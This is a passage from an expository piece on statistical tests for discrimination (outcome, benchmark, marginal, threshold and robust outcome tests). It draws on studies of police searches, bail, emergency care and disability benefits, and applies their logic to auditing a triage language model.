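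Comparing only patients with identical risks would remove the bias completely, but it would also make the outcome test useless. Among referred patients with a 40% risk, about 40% will have an emergency in either group, whether the threshold is 10% or 20%. The test works only because different thresholds exclude different patients, and this comparison removes that difference. An investigator who has the full text the language model read could easily make this mistake by adjusting for all of it.

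Gaebler and Goel instead combine the outcome test with the benchmark test. They prove that at least one of the two tests must be right if the risk distributions satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property. This property holds when the share of patients at each risk level who belong to group B only rises, or only falls, as risk increases. If B then has both a lower referral rate and a higher success rate, it must face a higher threshold. In the table above, the double standard produces both differences. When B has a lower true risk, both rates are lower, so the analyst draws no conclusion, whereas the outcome test alone gives a false alarm.

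The drawback is that some real double standards go undetected, because a sicker group can face a higher threshold and still have an equal or higher referral rate. The condition can also fail, as in the second version of the drivers' example, where the group with the wider spread makes up a larger share of the drivers at both extremes. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions, but they did not examine medicine. It may fail in triage if one group's emergencies are harder to recognise.

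### Can behaviour make the average equal the threshold?

In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999) proposed a different solution, arguing that drivers and police respond to each other until the average and the threshold are the same.

In their model, a conviction is worth 1 to the police and a search costs t, so a search is worthwhile only if the driver is carrying drugs with a probability of at least t. A driver who carries drugs gains u if the police don't search the car and loses j if they do. If the probability of a search is γ, the expected gain is (1 − γ)u − γj. Suppose that young men in rented cars carried drugs with a probability above t. The police would search all of them, and carrying drugs would no longer pay. If the probability were below t, the police would never search them, and carrying drugs would become attractive again. In equilibrium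 neither side gains by changing its behaviour. This requires

γ = u / (u + j),

and drivers of every type carry drugs with probability t.

If one type of driver loses four times as much by being caught as they gain by carrying drugs, the police search 20% of that type. If the loss equals the gain, they search 50%. Searches of both types succeed at the same rate, t. No driver's probability of carrying drugs is above the threshold, so there are no infra-marginal drivers and the success rate equals the threshold. A prejudiced officer acts as if searching one race had a lower cost. This lowers the success rate for that race, so the outcome test is valid.

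Knowles and colleagues applied the test to 1,590 searches on a Maryland motorway between 1995 and 1999. About 63% of the drivers searched were Black, compared with 18% of motorists on the road. The police found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers they searched, 32% of the White drivers and 11% of the Hispanic drivers. Under the model, these rates indicate that the police were prejudiced against Hispanic drivers but not against Black drivers.

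The outcome test's result depends on what counts as success. In the published version of their paper, Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) add that the analysis suggests bias against White drivers if the police care only about finding large amounts of drugs. Becker had similarly wanted analysts to consider interest rates as well as loan defaults. In triage, a test that counts every hospital admission as a success could give a different result from one that counts only lifesaving treatment.

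The model also makes strong assumptions about behaviour. Simoiu and colleagues cite the criticism that it requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is. Dharmapala and Ross dispute the assumption that the police see every driver. If the police see a driver only with probability m, they must search a share u / (m(u + j)) of the drivers they see to deter them from carrying drugs. If the gain u and the cost j are equal and m is 40%, that share is 0.5/0.4, or 125%, which is impossible. Drivers who cannot be deterred always carry drugs, and the police search them whenever they see them. These drivers are far above the search threshold, so the problem of infra-marginality returns. If they were more common among Black motorists, unprejudiced police would have a higher success rate with Black drivers, and the nearly equal rates in Maryland would be a sign of prejudice. Dharmapala and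 Ross conclude that the same data are compatible with prejudice against Black men, no prejudice, or prejudice in their favour.

Persico and Todd, in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, defend the approach by extending it to officers with different prejudices and drivers with different motives. Evidence is mixed on whether average and marginal searches succeed equally often. In North Carolina, searches succeeded 52% of the time when officers had seen suspected contraband, compared with 29% for all searches, which is hard to reconcile with a single rate for every type of driver. But Feigenberg and Miller (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, found that Texas troopers' search rates were unrelated to their success rates. If the more active troopers' additional searches had been much less productive than the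 average search, their success rates should have been lower, unless these troopers were also better at choosing whom to search.

Even if the model of drivers' behaviour were right, it would not apply to patients. People don't choose whether to have a stroke based on how likely a language model is to refer them. If a language model began to refer everyone with sudden weakness on one side of the body, strokes would not become less common among these patients, so their risk would not fall to the threshold. Patients may respond in other ways, such as exaggerating their pain when they learn that the language model rarely refers patients, but this changes the model's input without pushing all types of patients towards the same risk.

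In an appendix, Knowles and colleagues cover the case in which the frequency of searches does not affect whether drivers are guilty. The police then search everyone for whom the evidence of guilt is above a cut-off, and unprejudiced officers equalise success rates across groups only for drivers exactly at the cut-off. Above it, the success rate rises with the strength of the evidence, whereas in the equilibrium model it is the same for all drivers. The appendix clearly fits referred patients better, because someone with crushing chest pain and falling blood pressure is more likely to need emergency care than someone with mild chest discomfort and normal vital signs, even if a cautious language model refers both.

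## Can outcomes be compared only for patients near the cut-off?

A patient is marginal if their estimated risk is at the decision threshold, where the decision maker is indifferent between referring them and not referring them. The marginal outcome test compares success rates among these patients only. Suppose a doctor with accurate risk estimates refers men whose risk is at least 10% and women whose risk is at least 20%. About 10% of the marginal men and 20% of the marginal women will have an emergency, regardless of how many patients of either sex are far above the threshold, so the comparison avoids the problem of infra-marginality. But hospital records don't show which of the referred patients the doctor almost sent home, so a researcher has to identify the marginal patients in some other way.

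### Strict and lenient decision makers

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) found the margin by comparing American bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Judges are assigned cases largely by chance, and some release more defendants than others. Since the judges see similar defendants, the additional defendants a lenient judge releases are those a stricter judge would have detained. Their rate of misconduct, such as missing a court date or committing another crime, is the outcome at the margin. A judge who is biased against Black defendants releases them only if they pose a lower risk than the White defendants he releases at the margin, so marginal Black defendants should commit less misconduct than marginal White ones. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang concluded that judges were biased against Black defendants.

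The same method would work in triage if a rota assigned patients to doctors at random. Suppose one doctor refers patients whose risk is at least 10% and another refers only those whose risk is at least 20%. The table applies these thresholds to group A from the earlier examples and to the version of group B with a lower true risk. Each doctor sees 1,000 patients from each group.

| Group | Lenient doctor refers | Emergencies among them | Strict doctor refers | Emergencies among them |
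|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 95 | 200 | 80 |
| B, lower true risk | 200 | 55 | 100 | 40 |

In both groups, the lenient doctor refers 100 more patients and finds 15 more emergencies, so

success rate at the margin = (additional emergencies) / (additional referrals) = 15/100 = 15%.

The equal rates correctly indicate that both groups face the same thresholds, whereas the ordinary outcome test wrongly indicated discrimination. With only two doctors, the result describes patients between their two thresholds. With many doctors whose leniency differs slightly, a researcher can calculate the ratio for each step in leniency and come close to a single threshold. Economists call the quantity at each step a marginal treatment effect.

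The calculation assumes that the doctors differ only in how readily they refer, so the lenient doctor refers every patient the strict one would. Economists call this monotonicity. Suppose the lenient doctor is also worse at recognising strokes and sends home 20 of the patients in group A who have a 40% risk. She then refers 280 patients, of whom 87 have an emergency. That is 80 more referrals and 7 more emergencies than for the strict doctor, a marginal success rate of about 9%. This rate does not match any patient's risk, because nobody in the group has a risk between 5% and 15%.

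An investigator can make the same language model stricter or more lenient, for instance by changing the number of beds it has to fill, instead of comparing different decision-makers. Two studies of American hospitals had no random assignment of patients to stricter or more lenient doctors and relied on assumptions about how doctors decide.

### Treatment after a heart attack

Chandra and Staiger (2010), in *Identifying Provider Prejudice in Healthcare*, examined the records of 138,957 patients on Medicare, the public insurance that covers most older Americans, who had heart attacks in 1994 and 1995. Doctors had to decide whether to reopen the blocked artery within 12 hours (reperfusion), usually with a drug that dissolves clots. They gave this treatment to 21% of the men and 16% of the women, and to 19% of the White patients and 12% of the Black patients. After adjustment for the information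 in patients' charts, the gap between the sexes was less than one percentage point, but Black patients were still about four points less likely to receive the treatment.

The outcome was how much the treatment improved survival. By Becker's reasoning, if doctors required a larger expected benefit before treating Black patients, the Black patients they treated should gain more.

Chandra and Staiger could not identify the marginal patients, because doctors see things that charts omit. They instead compared patients who were equally likely to be treated. Let m be the benefit that the chart predicts, ε the doctor's adjustment for everything the chart leaves out, and t_g the threshold for group g. The doctor treats the patient if m + ε is at least t_g. If I = m − t_g is the distance between the predicted benefit and the threshold, then

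average benefit among treated patients = t_g + I + E[ε | ε ≥ −I].

The value of I determines how likely a patient is to be treated, so researchers can estimate I from how often doctors treat patients with similar charts. If ε has the same distribution in both groups, the last two terms are equal for patients with the same I. Any difference in average benefit between the groups at that I is then a difference between their thresholds.

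Suppose the chart predicts a benefit of two months for a man whose threshold is three months, and four months for a woman whose threshold is five. Both are one month short of their thresholds, so they are equally likely to be treated. But treated women like her gain two months more on average than treated men like him. Matching patients on their probability of treatment preserves this difference, while matching them on predicted benefit would remove it, just as matching on risk makes the ordinary outcome test useless.

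Chandra and Staiger weighted the records so that all groups had the same distribution of treatment probabilities as the treated women, and then did the same using the distribution for the treated Black patients. In the first comparison, reperfusion raised men's chance of surviving 30 days by 2.4 percentage points, and the gain for women was 1.0 point smaller. In the second, it raised White patients' chance by 1.3 points, and the gain for Black patients was 2.0 points smaller. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. A higher threshold for women or Black patients should have produced a larger gain for them. At the upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals, the gain is about 0.2 points larger for women and 0.4 points larger for Black patients.

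Chandra and Staiger therefore found no evidence of prejudice and suggested medical reasons for the smaller gains. Women who received the treatment were more likely to die in the first three days, perhaps from strokes, a known side effect. The treatment works less well after a delay, and 43% of Black patients reached the hospital within six hours of their chest pain starting, compared with 54% of White patients. Doctors may also have treated some women and Black patients despite a small expected benefit, out of concern for fairness or fear of lawsuits.

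The study could have missed prejudice if the charts left out something that affected both treatment and survival. To check for this, Chandra and Staiger compared their overall estimate with the results of nine randomised trials. In both, treatment improved survival by 1.9 percentage points. This supports their estimate of the average effect, but the comparison pools the groups, so it can't confirm the differences between them.

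The comparison could also mislead if ε varies less in one group. If doctors spend less time examining Black patients, they will find fewer who would benefit unusually well. The average gain among treated Black patients will then be smaller, which could hide a higher threshold. If ε does vary less in a group, that group's gain should also rise less steeply with the probability of treatment. The gain rose more steeply for women than for men, which counts against this explanation for women. The estimated slope was the same for Black and White patients, but it was so imprecise that the true difference could be very large.

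Like the ordinary outcome test, this test can't distinguish prejudice against women from a consistent underestimate of their benefit, so the finding is evidence against both. But the study would also find no difference if doctors held women to a higher threshold and overestimated their benefit by the same amount. This is possible because few trials reported results by sex.

### Returns to the emergency department

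*Testing for the Role of Prejudice in Emergency Departments Using Bounceback Rates* (Anwar and Fang, 2011) studies the decision to send a patient home. A "bounceback" is a patient who returns to the emergency department within 72 hours. A doctor who cares less about one group will send its members home at a higher risk, so more of them should come back with a serious condition that the doctor missed.

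To deal with infra-marginality, Anwar and Fang looked only at patients who had diagnostic tests before they went home. In their model, doctors admit patients whose risk is clearly high, discharge those whose risk is clearly low, and test the rest. Doctors choose from a continuous range of tests and use one just accurate enough to decide between admission and discharge. After a negative result, the patient's risk is exactly at the threshold for discharge.

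For example, suppose doctors discharge patients at a 1% risk and admit them at 50%. By Bayes' theorem, a patient who starts at 10% needs a test that misses about 8% of serious problems and gives a false alarm in about 10% of healthy patients. A patient who starts at 5% needs only a test that misses about 18%, with false alarms in about 4%. If both test negative, they go home at a 1% risk. Everyone in a group who goes home after a test is then a marginal patient, so the average return rate equals the threshold.

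The data covered most of 2006 and 2007 and included about 1.1 million discharges after tests in each of New Jersey and California. Anwar and Fang counted a return only if the patient was admitted for, or died of, one of a list of serious conditions, such as a heart attack, stroke or appendicitis, and had received a different diagnosis at the first visit. Such returns followed 0.07% of discharges after tests in New Jersey and 0.14% in California.

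After adjustment for age, sex, insurance and hospital, the return rates of Black and Hispanic patients did not differ significantly from those of White patients in either state. Asian patients in California returned more often than White patients, by about 4 in 10,000 discharges, where the rate for White patients was 15 in 10,000. The difference was close to the conventional limit of statistical significance, and Anwar and Fang describe it as some evidence of prejudice against Asian patients.

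Because serious returns are rare, even these large samples cannot rule out a difference. The 95% confidence interval for Black patients in California extends to about 3 additional returns per 10,000 discharges, a fifth of the White rate. The study also excluded about 68% of California's hospitals and a quarter of New Jersey's, mainly because they did not record diagnostic tests reliably.

Counting returns can also undercount missed emergencies. Anwar and Fang assume that everybody with a missed serious problem comes back, but a patient may die at home or go elsewhere. The New Jersey data recorded only returns to the same hospital. Counting only same-hospital returns in California didn't change the results for Black and Hispanic patients, but this check can't account for patients who never returned to any hospital. If Black patients were less likely to return after a missed heart attack, the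 return rates could be equal even though doctors sent Black patients home at a higher risk.

The most doubtful assumption is that doctors can choose a test with exactly the accuracy they need. A brain scan might reduce a patient's risk from 10% to 0.1%, far below the threshold, which would bring back the problem of infra-marginality. Anwar and Fang tested two consequences of their model. The first is that patients sent home without tests should return less often than patients sent home after tests, because the untested patients' risk was already below the threshold. This was true overall but not for patients aged 65 or over, who in New Jersey returned after 0.19% of discharges without tests and 0.13% of discharges with them.

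The second prediction is that the accuracy of the tests should not affect the return rate. In patients under 65, the return rate was unrelated to whether doctors had used more accurate tests, such as scans. But patients who had more tests returned more often, which contradicts the model. Anwar and Fang suggest that doctors order many tests when they are unsure what to look for. If so, some patients go home at a higher risk than others, and their average return rate does not equal the threshold.

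### Disability benefits and rejected applicants

The two medical studies followed patients whom doctors treated or sent home. An outcome test can also follow people who were refused something they asked for. Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, consider applications for disability insurance in the United States, where the authorities reject women more often than men. If women need stronger evidence of disability than men do, a larger share of the rejected women than of the rejected men should be unable to work, and a smaller share should have a job afterwards.

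Low and Pistaferri show in a simulation that this test can fail even when the sexes are identical in every relevant respect. Half the applicants of each sex are disabled. The evaluator's estimates have the same distribution for disabled men as for disabled women, and the same distribution for non-disabled men as for non-disabled women. The evaluator awards benefits to men whose estimated probability of disability is above 41%, but requires 50% for women. After rejection, all non-disabled applicants work and no disabled applicants do. The results are as follows.

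| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for an award | 41% | 50% |
| Disabled applicants rejected | 45% | 57% |
| Other applicants rejected | 60% | 77% |
| All applicants rejected | 53% | 67% |
| Rejected applicants who work afterwards | 57% | 57% |

The higher threshold rejects more disabled women but also more women who can work, so the proportions among the rejected hardly change and the outcome test detects no discrimination.

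This failure depends on miscalibrated estimates, although Low and Pistaferri assume in their model that the evaluator predicts disability accurately. The evaluator estimated a probability of disability below 41% for every rejected man, yet 43% of these men were disabled. With calibrated estimates, the additional women rejected under the higher threshold would all have a probability between 41% and 50%. This is higher than for anyone rejected under the lower threshold, so rejecting these women would raise the share of disabled people among rejected women. The example is a good reason to check calibration before an outcome test, even when the errors are the same for both groups.

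Low and Pistaferri also warn that other people's decisions can affect the outcome. If employers discriminate against women, fewer rejected women will find work even if the authorities treated both sexes equally. In triage, hospital admission is a poor measure of whether a referral was justified if the hospital's doctors hold one group to a higher threshold for admission.

Low and Pistaferri instead propose using surveys in which people report whether their health limits their work. They predict each applicant's limitation from the information available to the evaluator and compare rejection rates for men and women with the same prediction. They find strong evidence that the authorities hold women to a higher threshold. This conclusion depends on how accurately men and women describe their own health.

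### What does a gap at the margin prove?

Even if a researcher identifies the marginal patients without error, a difference in their success rates between groups may not prove bias. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2022) argue in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that it does so only if the threshold is the same for everybody within a group.

Suppose a doctor refers people who live alone when their risk of an emergency is at least 5%, because nobody would call an ambulance for them if they got worse, and everyone else when it is at least 15%. She uses this rule for both group A and group B, and half of each group lives alone. In group A, many people who live alone have a risk close to 5%, while those who live with others are far below 15%. The marginal patients in A therefore live alone, and 5% of them have an emergency. In group B, the people who live alone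 are all well above 5%, while many who live with others are close to 15%. The marginal patients in B therefore live with others, and 15% of them have an emergency. The test suggests that B faces a threshold three times as high, although the doctor would make the same decision about any two patients with the same risk and living situation.

Canay and colleagues prove that if the threshold varies with other characteristics, an unbiased decision maker can produce a gap, a biased one can produce none, and the gap can even suggest bias against the wrong group. This can happen even when the other characteristics are equally common in both groups, as in the example. Randomly assigning cases to strict and lenient decision makers does not solve the problem, because it only identifies which cases are at the margin. Canay and colleagues apply this criticism to the bail study, whose model allowed a judge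 to accept a higher risk from, say, defendants with jobs and children.

If each group has a single threshold, the test is valid even when the groups have different risk distributions, and the gap measures the difference between the thresholds. In Becker's terms, the gap is how much worse an outcome the decision maker is willing to accept in order to discriminate. If a judge releases White defendants up to a 30% risk of misconduct and Black defendants only up to 20%, she accepts a risk ten percentage points higher from White defendants at the margin.

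In a reply, the economist Peter Hull (2021) argued that the test detects departures from accurate statistical discrimination, which include mistaken beliefs as well as prejudice. A doctor who estimates risk accurately and applies one threshold to everyone will have the same success rate at the margin in every group, so a gap shows that the doctor is doing something else. On this interpretation, the gap in the example of people who live alone correctly shows a departure, because the doctor does not decide only by risk. Canay and colleagues would not call her biased, since her threshold doesn't depend on the group. The disagreement matters most when a decision maker has legitimate aims besides the measured outcome, as when a doctor considers a patient's circumstances at home.

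For a language model, the investigator has the full text of each case and can check whether the threshold varies with circumstances such as living alone. If it does, the investigator can compare the groups separately among patients who live alone and among those who don't. Canay and colleagues allow the threshold to vary with characteristics that both the decision maker and the researcher can see, so these separate comparisons would meet their objection for every characteristic the investigator thinks to check. The comparisons still could not distinguish a double standard from a consistent misjudgment of one group's risk.

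## How can thresholds be inferred when the risk estimates are hidden?

Police records show whether an officer searched a car and what the search found, but not how likely the officer thought the driver was to have drugs. Hospital records usually lack a comparable risk estimate too. The threshold test of Simoiu and colleagues uses a statistical model to deal with this missing information. The analyst assumes that the distribution of risk in each group has a certain general shape, then estimates the distributions and the thresholds together by finding values that make the recorded decisions and outcomes plausible.

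### The threshold test

The test needs four facts about each stop: the driver's race, the officer's department, whether the officer searched, and whether the search found contraband. The model has three steps for a driver of race r stopped by department d.

1. The officer estimates the probability p that the driver has contraband. Across drivers, p follows a beta distribution with mean φ_rd and concentration λ_rd.
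2. The officer searches if p is at least t_rd, the department's threshold for that race.
3. A search finds contraband with probability p.

The randomness in the first step comes from which drivers the police happen to stop, so an officer's judgment of each driver can be completely predictable. If an officer notices a shaking hand and nobody records it, its effect is still included in the spread of p. The analyst doesn't have to adjust for it, so the threshold test avoids the benchmark test's difficulty with unrecorded signs. The third step assumes that officers' estimates are accurate. As a result, the threshold test, like the outcome test, can't distinguish a consistent underestimate of one group's risk from a higher threshold for that group.

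The mean φ is the share of stopped drivers who have contraband. The concentration λ determines the spread of p, which has a standard deviation of √(φ(1 − φ)/(λ + 1)). When λ is high, the drivers' risks are close together. In the earlier example of two groups of drivers, the second group's λ was 26.5 in the first version and 6.2 in the version with the wider spread.

Each set of values implies a search rate, Pr(p ≥ t_rd), and a success rate, E[p | p ≥ t_rd]. The analyst compares these with the recorded numbers of searches and successful searches. This comparison needs only the totals for each race and department, so having more stops doesn't make the analysis harder.

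### Why the test needs many departments

Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (φ, λ and t), but the records provide only two rates. In the drivers' example, thresholds of 35% and 25% for the second group produced exactly the same rates. Statisticians call such a threshold "not identified" because even an unlimited number of stops would not determine it.

Simoiu and colleagues therefore restrict how the risk distributions can vary:

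φ_rd = logit⁻¹(φ_r + φ_d)

λ_rd = exp(λ_r + λ_d)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and logit⁻¹ converts the logit back to the probability. Each race and each department contributes one term to the mean and one to the concentration, and the department terms are zero for the largest department. Suppose φ_r is −2 for group A and −1.5 for group B. In the largest department, 12% of A and 18% of B have contraband. In a department with φ_d = 0.5, the figures are 18% and 27%. In every department, the odds for B are about 1.65 times the odds for A.

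With D departments and R races, this leaves 2(D + R − 1) unknowns for the risk distributions and DR for the thresholds. For 100 departments and four races, the total number of unknowns falls from 1,200 to 606, which is fewer than the 800 rates in the records. Departments that differ in strictness now provide information about different parts of related risk distributions.

With D departments and R races, the model has fewer unknowns than rates only if (D − 2)(R − 2) is greater than 2. With three races, that takes at least five departments. With two groups the product is always zero, so an audit that compared only women and men would have two more unknowns than rates however many hospitals it included. Splitting each sex into older and younger patients would give four groups, but the additive terms would then have to describe all four.

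The test also uses prior distributions, which represent how plausible each value is before the analyst looks at the data. The priors for the race terms are wide. For the mean, two standard deviations in either direction span 2% to 98% of drivers having contraband. The priors for the departments are hierarchical. A department's threshold for Asian drivers, for example, comes from a statewide distribution of such thresholds, whose centre and width the analyst also estimates. The estimate for a department that has stopped only a few Asian drivers therefore stays close to the state average, while a large department's estimate depends mainly on its own records. Simoiu and colleagues found the same main results with broader priors.

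### Results from North Carolina

The 4.5 million stops by local police in North Carolina took place from 2009 to 2014. Simoiu and colleagues excluded the state patrol, which made 47% of all stops in the state but only 12% of searches. The thresholds in the table are averages across departments. Each has a 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

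| Drivers | Search rate | Success rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14 to 16) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3 to 10) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5 to 8) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11 to 16) |

The success rates are far above the thresholds because most searched drivers are not marginal. At these thresholds, an officer accepts about six unsuccessful searches of White drivers for each successful one, and about 13 for Black drivers. The success rates for the two groups differ by only three percentage points, so the difference in treatment looks much smaller under the outcome test than under the threshold test.

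The two tests give different results for Asian drivers. Searches of Asian drivers succeeded less often than searches of White drivers, which counts as a sign of discrimination under the outcome test. But the thresholds estimated by the threshold test are nearly equal for the two groups, and their intervals overlap.

In Raleigh, where searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of White drivers, the estimated thresholds are 6% for Black drivers and 9% for White drivers. The estimated share of drivers with a risk above 20% is four times as large among Black drivers, which accounts for the higher success rate. Simoiu and colleagues point out that all three tests indicate discrimination against Hispanic drivers in Raleigh, so the outcome test's result for Black drivers is the exception, and that discrimination against White drivers would conflict with earlier research. The argument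 from earlier research is reasonable, but it isn't independent support for the new test because it relies on already knowing the likely answer.

### How well does the model hold up?

The fitted model reproduces the recorded rates closely, with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points for search rates and 2.9 points for success rates. This good fit supports the model less strongly than a poor fit would have counted against it, because different thresholds can fit the same rates.

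Officers don't apply exactly the same threshold at every stop. Simoiu and colleagues generated artificial data in which the threshold varied randomly between stops, with a standard deviation of up to five percentage points. When they ran the test again on these data, the gap between the groups remained. Five points is a large variation, since lowering the threshold for Black drivers by that amount in every department would more than triple their search rate.

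A threshold that varies systematically would be a bigger problem. If officers searched more readily at night and stopped more Black drivers at night, Black drivers would face a lower average threshold even if officers ignored race. The analysts ran the test separately by year, time of day, age and sex, and each time found lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for White drivers.

The law also sets different standards for different searches. Officers need less evidence to search somebody on probation, and searches after an arrest are often routine. Simoiu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only searches that officers justified by probable cause, leaving out cases that might involve probation. The thresholds were 40% for White drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. The gap remained, but the White threshold rose from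 15% to 40%, so the level of an estimated threshold depends heavily on which decisions the analyst includes.

A difference in thresholds between groups could still have two explanations other than discrimination. Officers might reasonably search on weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious crime, and the records don't show what they expected to find. They might also have a lower threshold in heavily policed neighbourhoods, where a search takes less effort. Similarly, a triage model might refer patients with a suspected stroke at a lower risk than patients with a suspected fracture, which could lower the average threshold for a group in which strokes are more common.

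As a final check, Simoiu and colleagues replaced race with the day of the week and then with the season. The test found only small differences in thresholds, as it should. This check is easy to pass, because drivers stopped on Tuesdays probably have much the same risk distribution as those stopped on Wednesdays. A harder check would compare two groups with different risk distributions and the same threshold.

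### A faster version

Fitting the original model is slow. The computer has to try many combinations of values, and for each one it calculates the search and success rates and how they would change if the values changed slightly. These calculations take a long time with a beta distribution. On data about police in New York, one fit took nearly two hours, and a full set of checks requires dozens of fits.

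Pierson and colleagues made the test about a hundred times faster by replacing the beta distribution with what they call a discriminant distribution. In triage terms, suppose that a share φ of patients have an emergency, and that a single number x, the signal, summarises how ill each patient appears. Among patients without an emergency, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among patients with an emergency, the mean is δ and the standard deviation is still 1. By Bayes' theorem, the risk of a patient with signal x is

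g(x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) × exp(−δx + δ²/2)).

The discriminant distribution is the distribution of these risks across patients. The number δ measures how well the signal separates emergencies from other cases. If we pick one patient with an emergency and one without at random, the first has the higher signal 76% of the time when δ is 1 and 92% of the time when δ is 2. The two standard deviations must be equal, because otherwise a higher signal would not always mean a higher risk.

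A threshold on risk then corresponds to a threshold on the signal, and the rates are areas under normal curves, which a computer can compute quickly. For example, suppose φ is 10%, δ is 2 and the risk threshold is 10%. Solving g(x) = 0.10 gives x = 1. The model refers the 84% of emergencies and the 16% of other patients whose signal is above 1. Out of 1,000 patients, it refers 84 with an emergency and 143 without, so the referral rate is 22.7% and the success rate is 37%.

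Pierson and colleagues used 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York from 2008 to 2012 to study the decision to frisk someone for a weapon. Their new version of the threshold test took 42 seconds to fit, compared with 5,977 seconds for the beta version, and the two versions' thresholds had a correlation of 0.95. Within the same precinct, the thresholds for Black and Hispanic pedestrians were consistently lower than those for White pedestrians.

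The analysts also extended the test to the initial decision to stop someone. Police don't record the people they pass, so the analysts used census data to estimate whom officers encountered, assuming that officers were equally likely to meet anyone who lived in the precinct. They estimated thresholds of about 6% for White pedestrians, 2% for Hispanic pedestrians and 1% for Black pedestrians. The estimates hardly changed when the analysts halved or doubled the assumed share of White people on the street. An audit of a public chatbot could have the same problem if hospitals recorded only the people who came in after the chatbot referred them.

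### What the assumed curve contributes

Gaebler and Goel criticise the threshold test because its results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and the data alone do not identify the thresholds. The example of 1,000 patients shows why, since all three situations in the table produce exactly the same referral and success rates.

| Emergencies among 1,000 patients | δ | Threshold | Referred | Emergencies referred | Emergencies missed |
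|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 10% | 227 | 84 | 16 |
| 120 | 1.51 | 16% | 227 | 84 | 36 |
| 150 | 1.12 | 22% | 227 | 84 | 66 |

If nobody follows up the patients who stay at home, the number of missed emergencies is unknown, and the threshold could be 10% or 22%.

Data from a second hospital can help show which row is correct. Suppose this hospital has the same kind of patients as in the first row but uses a 20% threshold. It refers 144 of 1,000 patients, of whom 72 have an emergency. If 120 of its 1,000 patients had emergencies, δ would have to be 1.66 to produce these figures, whereas the first hospital's figures require a δ of 1.51. The second row is therefore impossible if δ is the same in both hospitals, but it may still be correct if one hospital's patients are easier to assess than the other's.

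The threshold test does the same thing with many departments at once. Its results depend on the additive terms that link the departments and on the type of curve. The high correlation between the beta and discriminant versions suggests that switching between two smooth curves makes little difference, at least in New York. But both versions use the same kind of additive terms, so comparing them doesn't show how much the results depend on those terms.

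### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel's alternative, which they call the robust outcome test, is the combination of the benchmark and outcome tests described earlier. It assumes the monotone likelihood ratio property rather than a particular curve. This property requires the ratio f₁(r)/f₀(r) to only rise or only fall as risk r increases, where f₁(r) and f₀(r) are the densities of risk in groups 1 and 0.

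To prove that a lower referral rate and a higher success rate together imply a higher threshold, suppose that group 1 has both but its threshold is no higher than group 0's. Under the monotone ratio, one of the groups has generally higher risks, and this remains true among patients above any given cut-off.

If group 1 has the higher risks, the share of its patients above group 0's threshold is at least as large as the share of group 0's patients above it. Group 1's own threshold is the same or lower, which can only add referrals. Group 1's referral rate therefore can't be lower than group 0's, which contradicts the data.

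If group 0 has the higher risks, then among patients above group 0's threshold, the average risk is at least as high in group 0 as in group 1. A lower threshold for group 1 adds patients with lower risks, which reduces group 1's success rate. That rate therefore can't be higher than group 0's, which again contradicts the data, so group 1 must face the higher threshold.

As in the drivers' example, the ratio need not be monotone when risk is more spread out in one group. Gaebler and Goel's *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* gives an example in which a bank lends to everybody who is at least 50% likely to repay. It lends to 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and to 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. Because the second group has a lower lending rate and a higher repayment rate, the robust test indicates discrimination against it, although the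 threshold is the same for everyone.

For beta distributions, the property holds if the two curves cross exactly once. Equal concentrations are enough for this. For discriminant distributions, it holds only if δ is the same in both groups, meaning that emergencies are equally easy to recognise in both.

This is a serious restriction in triage. Suppose that 10% of men and 10% of women have an emergency and the threshold is 10% for both, but δ is 2 for men and 1 for women because women's symptoms are less distinctive. The model refers 23% of the men, with a success rate of 37%, and 35% of the women, with a success rate of 20%. The robust test wrongly indicates that men face a higher threshold, although the thresholds are equal. The model also misses 31% of the women's emergencies, compared with 16% of the men's.

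### Simulations and California police stops

Gaebler and Goel tested how much moderate violations of the condition matter. They took estimated risk distributions from lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions, and tried thresholds at every percentile from the 1st to the 99th for each group. The robust test almost always identified the right group when it gave a result. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination where there was none, or discrimination against the group that had the advantage.

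The robust test gave no result in many of the simulations for law school admissions, where the groups' average chances of passing the bar exam differed most. Gaebler and Goel explain that the test tends to miss smaller double standards when the groups' average risks are far apart.

The proof also extends to decision makers without a sharp threshold, whose probability of acting rises gradually with risk, for example as

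Pr(act | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(t_g − r))).

Here t_g is the risk at which group g has a 50% chance of the decision, and k determines how steeply that chance rises. The guarantee holds if k is the same for both groups. In simulations where the chance rose gradually with risk, the robust test remained mostly accurate, but the ordinary outcome test became less accurate. When the groups' average risks differed greatly and the decision maker responded weakly to risk, the ordinary test nearly always indicated a lower threshold for the lower-risk group, whatever the true thresholds were.

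The main application covers 2.8 million stops in 2022 by 56 Californian law enforcement agencies, each of which stopped at least 1,000 Black, 1,000 Hispanic and 1,000 White people. The robust test indicates discrimination in searches when a group has a higher search rate and a lower success rate. This pattern appeared for Black people in 33 agencies and for Hispanic people in 32. Most of the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test indicated discrimination against White people compared with Black people in about a third of the agencies.

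Gaebler and Goel consider this last result implausible given earlier research and treat it as a reason to prefer their test. They could not check the monotone ratio in the Californian data, because officers recorded many details only when they searched someone. They rely instead on the fact that it held approximately in New York. If Californian officers found it much easier to recognise contraband in one group, some of the 33 results could be wrong.

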